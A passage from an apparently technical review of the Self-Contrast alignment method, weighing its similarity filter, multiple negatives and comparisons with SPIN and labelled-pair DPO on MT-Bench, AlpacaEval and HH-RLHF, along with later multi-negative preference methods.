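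The lost probability can go to unwanted answers. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named the effect likelihood displacement and showed that training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" could sharply raise the probability of "Yes". They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own answers. In over 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals, and the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

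Self-Contrast could produce similar pairs. If the SFT model nearly always refuses a request for swear words, most of the answers the filter keeps are refusals, like the reference answer. When the samples are more mixed, the filter should help, because it discards the answers most like the reference. But it may be measuring the wrong kind of similarity. Razin and colleagues' theory points to a score based on the internal vectors of the model in training. If $H(y)$ is the sum of these vectors over the positions in an answer, the score is

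$$H(y^*)\cdot H(y_j)-\lVert H(y^*)\rVert^2$$

The chosen answer lost the most probability in pairs with a high score. Two simpler measures, edit distance and the product of the answers' final internal vectors, didn't predict this drop. Razin and colleagues didn't test cosine similarity from a separate embedding model, the measure Self-Contrast uses. Their score also tends to be high when the rejected answer is longer than the chosen one, and a long, rambling negative can have little in common with the reference.

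Besides similarity, another proposed cause of displacement is the squeezing effect, in which lowering the probability of an already unlikely answer shifts probability to the model's current most likely output, including some from the chosen answer. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) argues that SPIN mitigates this because its negatives come from the current model. Self-Contrast has the same advantage at the start of training but gradually loses it. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that handle images and text, attributes squeezing to easy negatives, which a strict similarity filter tends to select. The filter may therefore reduce the displacement caused by similarity but increase the displacement caused by squeezing.

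A fall in the probability of chosen answers isn't always harmful. Won and colleagues suggest that to learn many different stylistic preferences, a model must spread its probability more widely, which leaves less for the chosen answers. They tested a variant of DPO that raises the probability of chosen answers. On one dataset, its win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of following instructions, was 24.0%, against 25.4 to 30.0% for ordinary DPO. The variant did better on questions that call for factual knowledge. Similarly, the survey in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) connects displacement with worse results in mathematics and reasoning, where few answers are correct. Displacing a reference solution to an arithmetic problem can therefore do more harm than displacing one of many acceptable replies about insomnia.

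Cho and colleagues' remedy replaces the rejected answer's probability in the loss with a mixture of its current and original probabilities. The mixture can't fall to zero, so pushing the rejected answer down eventually does little to lower the loss. If the two probabilities are mixed equally and the loss never rises, the chosen answer keeps at least half its original probability. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the small Qwen model scored 29.95% with this change and 27.45% with ordinary DPO. Cho and colleagues prove the bound for a single pair, but it extends to one prompt with many negatives and the same reference answer. If the average loss is no higher than at the start, at least one pair's loss is no higher either, and the bound for that pair applies to the reference answer they all share. Liu and colleagues use ordinary DPO and don't report whether their reference answers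 became more or less likely.

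## What the experiments measured and how far they support the method

### The models, data and benchmarks

Every model in Liu and colleagues' experiments derives from Mistral-7B, a 2023 model with seven billion parameters, so the scores show what helped a small model of that time. For UltraChat, they started from a public SFT model, zephyr-7b-sft-full, and trained it on 16,000 prompts, using only the first turn of each conversation. For Nectar, they trained their own SFT model on 144,000 top-ranked answers, then ran DPO on 18,000 of the same prompts. For HH-RLHF, they fine-tuned on 160,000 answers that human annotators had chosen over an alternative, then ran DPO on 16,000 prompts.

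The experiments compared Self-Contrast with the SFT model, one round of SPIN, and DPO on labelled pairs. On UltraChat and Nectar, the main measure was MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions on which GPT-4 scores each answer out of 10. The other measure, AlpacaEval, is the percentage of prompts on which a judge model prefers the tested model's answer to one from an older OpenAI model.

In the HH-RLHF test, the model answered 2,600 single-turn prompts, and the reward model Starling-RM scored each answer against the one the annotators had chosen. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the model's answer scored higher, so a model whose answers were as good as the chosen ones would win about half the time.

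### Where the gains came from

The table follows the method from the SFT model to 16 negatives. The percentages show how much of the total gain each step contributed.

| Training | MT-Bench, UltraChat | MT-Bench, Nectar | Win rate, HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 5.90 | 6.78 | 40.02 |
| One unfiltered negative (SPIN, one round) | 6.55 (67%) | 7.06 (44%) | 78.53 (85%) |
| One filtered negative | 6.75 (21%) | 7.28 (35%) | 82.26 (8%) |
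| Eight filtered negatives | 6.88 (13%) | 7.39 (17%) | 83.72 (3%) |
| 16 filtered negatives | 6.87 (−1%) | 7.41 (3%) | 85.45 (4%) |
| *For comparison: labelled-pair DPO* | 6.64 | 7.22 | 80.74 |

On UltraChat and HH-RLHF, most of the gain came from running DPO against a single random answer, which SPIN already did. The filter and the extra negatives account for a third of the gain on UltraChat, a little over half on Nectar and 15% on HH-RLHF. Results on AlpacaEval were much the same. With UltraChat, the SFT model scored 70.36 on AlpacaEval, one unfiltered negative raised this to 90.11, and 16 filtered negatives raised it to 92.63.

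The share of the gain credited to each step depends on the order in which the steps are added. Liu and colleagues found that adding negatives without the filter also helped, enough to outperform DPO trained on labelled pairs. If the extra negatives were added first, the filter's share might be smaller.

The experiments also lack a control for the extra training on the reference answers. Repeating SFT on the same 16,000 or 18,000 answers would show how much the negatives matter. Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on UltraChat, where another epoch of SFT lowered the average on six academic benchmarks from 58.14 to 57.23. Repetition alone is therefore unlikely to explain the UltraChat gain, but Nectar and HH-RLHF have no such check.

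The HH-RLHF win rate is also odd. If DPO only taught the model to imitate its references, the rate should approach 50%, yet it passed 80%. One plausible reason is that a small $\beta$ leads the model to exaggerate whatever distinguishes the references from its own answers, and Starling-RM scores the exaggerated answers higher. Another is that Liu and colleagues sampled the test answers at temperature 1.0, where a model with widely spread probabilities makes more mistakes. DPO may have helped partly by concentrating those probabilities.

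### The comparison with labelled pairs

With one filtered negative, Self-Contrast beat DPO trained on labelled pairs by 0.11 on UltraChat, 0.06 on Nectar and 1.5 points on HH-RLHF. With 16 negatives, the margins were 0.23, 0.19 and 4.7. Liu and colleagues conclude that the method outperforms DPO with feedback.

On Nectar and HH-RLHF, Self-Contrast also used preference labels, because those labels determined which answers served as references. Labelled-pair DPO used the same chosen answers and differed only in the rejected ones, so these runs compare two sources of negatives when the chosen answers have already been selected. The SFT model also benefited from this selection, on all 144,000 Nectar prompts. A developer whose good answers had never been compared with alternatives couldn't count on the same results.

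The Nectar baseline was also weaker than it needed to be. Each prompt comes with six lower-ranked answers, but labelled-pair DPO used only one, picked at random. Using all six would have been a fairer comparison with the version of Self-Contrast that used eight negatives.

UltraChat is the only dataset in the experiments built without preference selection, and in the UltraChat experiment the two methods trained on different data. Self-Contrast used UltraChat prompts, which the SFT model had already seen, while labelled-pair DPO used 16,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, with different prompts and answers from other models. This difference in data could easily affect the results more than the choice of method. Guo and colleagues found that SFT on UltraChat followed by DPO on UltraFeedback gave an average score of 57.67 on seven benchmarks, while using UltraFeedback for both stages gave 62.98.

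Labelled pairs also did better on academic tests with UltraChat. Over six benchmarks of science, common sense, knowledge, truthfulness and mathematics, labelled-pair DPO averaged 59.7, against 58.7 for the SFT model and at most 59.2 for Self-Contrast. On GSM8K, the school mathematics test, every Self-Contrast model scored slightly below the SFT model's 38.7, while labelled-pair DPO reached 40.6. On Nectar, Self-Contrast with eight negatives did better than labelled pairs, averaging 64.0 against 63.2, and its GSM8K score rose from 41.2 to 47.9. SPIN reached 46.3 on GSM8K, so most of that improvement was possible without the filter. With 16 negatives, Self-Contrast's Nectar average fell back to 63.3, the same as SPIN's.

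Liu and colleagues also claim that Self-Contrast with 18,000 prompts is competitive with DPO trained on three times as many labelled pairs. They trained DPO on increasingly large random samples from Nectar and compared its MT-Bench scores with those of Self-Contrast, keeping the prompts for Self-Contrast fixed. The result depends on how they scaled the training. They increased DPO's batch size along with the amount of data, so by their formula 54,000 labelled pairs would take about 105 training steps, compared with about 422 at a constant batch size of 128. They scaled Self-Contrast's batches in a similar way, which makes the comparison consistent, but a developer who had paid for three times as many labels would probably want to train for more steps.

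The gains from extra negatives also shrank as more were added, which Liu and colleagues say fits the ceiling in their theorem. This is weak support, because diminishing returns are very common in machine learning.

### How much of the difference could be noise

Liu and colleagues report no error bars or repeated training runs. MT-Bench is a small test, with only 160 scored answers. On Nectar, going from eight to 16 negatives raised the average score by 0.02, which amounts to about three extra points across all the answers. The filter's gain of 0.20 on UltraChat amounts to 32 points.

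An unplanned repeat of one MT-Bench measurement gives a hint of the noise. For UltraChat, Liu and colleagues picked the version of the SFT model whose score matched the one in the SPIN paper. Chen and colleagues had reported 5.94 there, and Liu and colleagues' table has 5.90. That gap of 0.04, with no training in between, is larger than either change from eight to 16 negatives but much smaller than the filter's gain. A single pair of scores can't establish how large the noise usually is, though, and it leaves out the variation between training runs.

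With 2,600 test prompts for HH-RLHF, the difference between two win rates near 80% has a standard error of roughly one percentage point. The filter's gain of 3.7 points is well outside this, as is the gain of 3.2 points from one negative to 16. The gains from one to eight negatives (1.5 points) and from eight to 16 (1.7 points) are less than two standard errors, as is the 1.5-point lead of one filtered negative over labelled pairs. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, and on Nectar the whole range from SPIN to 16 negatives is 1.1 points, about one standard error.

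The direction of the changes is more persuasive than their size. The filter raised the score in all five comparisons (two benchmarks on each of two datasets, plus HH-RLHF), and so did using eight negatives instead of one. The comparisons are not all independent, because both benchmarks tested the same trained models, but noise alone would probably not produce such a consistent pattern.

Liu and colleagues chose the retained share in a way that slightly favours Self-Contrast. They chose 25% after looking at MT-Bench scores, and 75% for HH-RLHF after comparing win rates, so they tuned the filter on the tests they report. SPIN had no equivalent setting to tune. On HH-RLHF, picking the better of two filtered runs would add less than half a point through chance in the test prompts, so tuning alone doesn't explain a 3.7-point gain.

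Another concern is that Liu and colleagues used the same model, Starling-RM, to check the filter's negatives, to guide the choice of retained share on HH-RLHF, and to produce the final score there. Its training data include material from HH-RLHF. The win rate therefore shows that an AI judge preferred the answers. No people checked them, although HH-RLHF was built to capture human preferences.

GPT-4 as a judge tends to favour long answers. Guo and colleagues saw this on AlpacaEval 2, the later version of the benchmark, even with its correction for length. The model with the longest answers in their comparison scored highest there but averaged much lower than their own method on the academic benchmarks. Liu and colleagues used the original AlpacaEval, which has no such correction, and did not report answer lengths. Their filter could favour longer answers. If short or fragmentary answers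 tend to resemble the reference less, the negatives will be shorter than the references, and DPO will train the model to write longer answers.

### More rounds of SPIN

The SPIN baseline ran for only one round, although repetition is central to that method. In Chen and colleagues' own experiments, the MT-Bench score rose from 5.94 to 6.46 after the first round, 6.65 after the second and 6.78 after the third. Self-Contrast scored higher, at 6.88, from almost the same starting point and with 16,000 prompts instead of 50,000.

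Liu and colleagues' version of SPIN was stronger from the start, however, reaching 6.55 in one round, perhaps because they replaced the RMSProp optimizer with AdamW, which they found worked better. If two more rounds had added as much as they did for Chen and colleagues, SPIN would have reached 6.87, level with Self-Contrast. Nobody seems to have run that comparison, which would also need to include the academic benchmarks. The two papers' results on those are hard to reconcile. Chen and colleagues' average rose by 2.7 points in the first round, and Liu and colleagues' by only 0.4. The papers also report different starting GSM8K scores for the SFT model, 26.76 and 38.7, so only changes within each paper mean much.

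Liu and colleagues present the single round as more efficient. In Chen and colleagues' timings on eight A100 processors, generating 64 answers took 6.7 seconds and training on 64 pairs took 10. At those speeds, three rounds of SPIN on 50,000 prompts would take about 26 hours. Self-Contrast on 16,000 prompts would take about 20 hours with eight negatives, 15 of them spent on sampling, and about 41 hours with 16 negatives. Liu and colleagues sampled with vLLM, which is built for fast generation, so their real time was probably much shorter. Still, the method doesn't obviously take less computing time per prompt than repeating SPIN. It is simpler to run, because all the sampling happens before DPO starts.

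### Later tests of more negatives

Later work on other tasks suggests that adding negatives often stops helping after the first few. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Post Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, trained language models to pick the next item a user would choose from a list of one right and 20 wrong candidates. On a music dataset, the DMPO method picked correctly 62.2% of the time with one negative, 63.3% with three and 58.5% with 15, even though the training loss kept falling. MPPO peaked at 69.2% with five negatives and fell to 66.5% with 19, while S-DPO improved steadily from 63.9% to 67.5%. The dataset has only 1,220 user histories, with a tenth of them held out for testing, so the smaller differences may be noise.

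Hu and colleagues attribute the collapse to easy negatives, which outnumber the informative ones and dominate the gradient. The severity of this problem depends on the method's loss. DMPO averages the negatives before applying the sigmoid, so they all get the same weight. Suppose the scaled gap between the right answer and a negative is 4 for seven negatives and 0 for an eighth. The average gap is 3.5, so every negative gets a weight of $\sigma(-3.5)$, about 0.03. Self-Contrast puts each negative in its own pair, so the hard one keeps a weight of 0.5 and each easy one gets about 0.02. Self-Contrast should therefore be less prone to this collapse than DMPO.

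Their remedy is nearly the reverse of the similarity filter. During training, it keeps the negatives to which the model assigns a higher probability than the right answer or, if there are none, the most probable group. On average, it kept 3.4 of 15 negatives. With 19 negatives, it raised DMPO's accuracy from 59.4% to 68.5%. Keeping the hardest negatives is safer in recommendation, where the data record which item the user chose, than for open-ended questions, where a highly probable answer may well be a good one.

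Two studies of models that handle images found a plateau. In *PerPO* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a model had to locate objects in pictures, and the overlap between its box and the true one gave an exact score for each sampled answer. Accuracy on one benchmark rose from 55.4% with two samples to 57.0% with eight and 57.4% with 12, and stayed there with 20. Zhu and colleagues think the extra samples no longer added variety. Their scores rule out most false negatives, so those can't explain the plateau.

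Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, kept the answer fixed and used mismatched images as negatives. Three negatives gave the best results, and five lowered the score on a test of visual hallucination. For one seven-billion-parameter model, training with three random images left its average score slightly lower than before this training, while three images selected for difficulty and variety raised it by 5%.

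Liu and colleagues' own results on UltraChat and Nectar match this pattern, with nearly all the improvement reached with eight negatives. But on HH-RLHF, the win rate was still rising at 16.

### Later methods that use the same kind of data

Discriminative fine-tuning, the method of Guo and colleagues, replaces both SFT and DPO with a single stage. In its simpler version, $s_\theta(y)$ is the average log-probability per token of answer $y$, and the loss for a prompt is

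$$\tau\log\left(\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\exp\frac{s_\theta(y_j)-s_\theta(y^*)}{\tau}\right)$$

The loss uses no frozen comparison model and divides the downward push among the negatives according to their average log-probability. With $\tau=0.3$, a negative with an average log-probability of −0.5 gets 88% of the push and one with −1.1 gets 12%, whereas Self-Contrast would treat the two equally at the start of training. The loss therefore concentrates on bad answers that the model is likely to give, without using an embedding model to find them.

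Guo and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on the preferred answers in UltraFeedback, so these references had also been selected. The full version of their method averaged 62.84 on seven benchmarks, compared with 61.79 for SFT alone and 62.98 for SFT followed by DPO on labelled pairs. Using two negatives per step scored higher than using one or four, by half a point or less. Generating the negatives with a prompt that told the model to be unhelpful gave 62.84, compared with 62.35 for a prompt that asked for truthful answers, so worse negatives helped only slightly.

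They also tested SPIN's loss with one, two and four negatives, and got average scores of 57.41, 57.80 and 57.42, all well below SFT. These runs started from the base model and skipped SFT, so the low scores count less against Self-Contrast than they appear to. Nearly all of the gap comes from IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, where SPIN with two negatives scored 23.11 and SFT scored 49.72. Their averages on the other six benchmarks are within about 0.2 points of each other. Training on pairs of good and bad answers apparently doesn't replace the SFT stage that Self-Contrast begins with.

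Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, tried to make SPIN more stable over many rounds. As the model's answers approach the references, the difference that SPIN trains on disappears, and if the two answers are identical, any model minimises the loss. Their method adds a third answer, $y_0$, from the model before the first round. With $y'$ for the current model's answer, the logistic form of the loss is

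$$-\log\sigma\left(\alpha\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}\right)-\gamma\log\sigma\left(\alpha\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_0\mid x)}\right)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are constants. The second term still gives the model something to learn when the first has faded. In a first round it has little to offer, because $y'$ and $y_0$ come from the same model, so it wouldn't help Self-Contrast unless someone added further rounds.

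The loss also drops the frozen comparison model, for a reason that does apply to Self-Contrast. DPO rewards an answer for becoming more likely than it was, but an answer's probability can rise a lot and still be lower than its rival's. Wang and colleagues observed this in SPIN, where the reference answers ended up with higher rewards than the model's own answers but lower probabilities. They trained on up to 50,000 UltraChat examples and report that their method, using a quarter of the data, matched or beat SFT on the full set.

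Zhipu AI's June 2024 report on its GLM-4 models lists Self-Contrast among the techniques used to align them, but it doesn't include a comparison of models trained with and without the method. No independent replication of the 2024 experiments seems to have appeared, so the direct evidence for the similarity filter still comes from Liu and colleagues.
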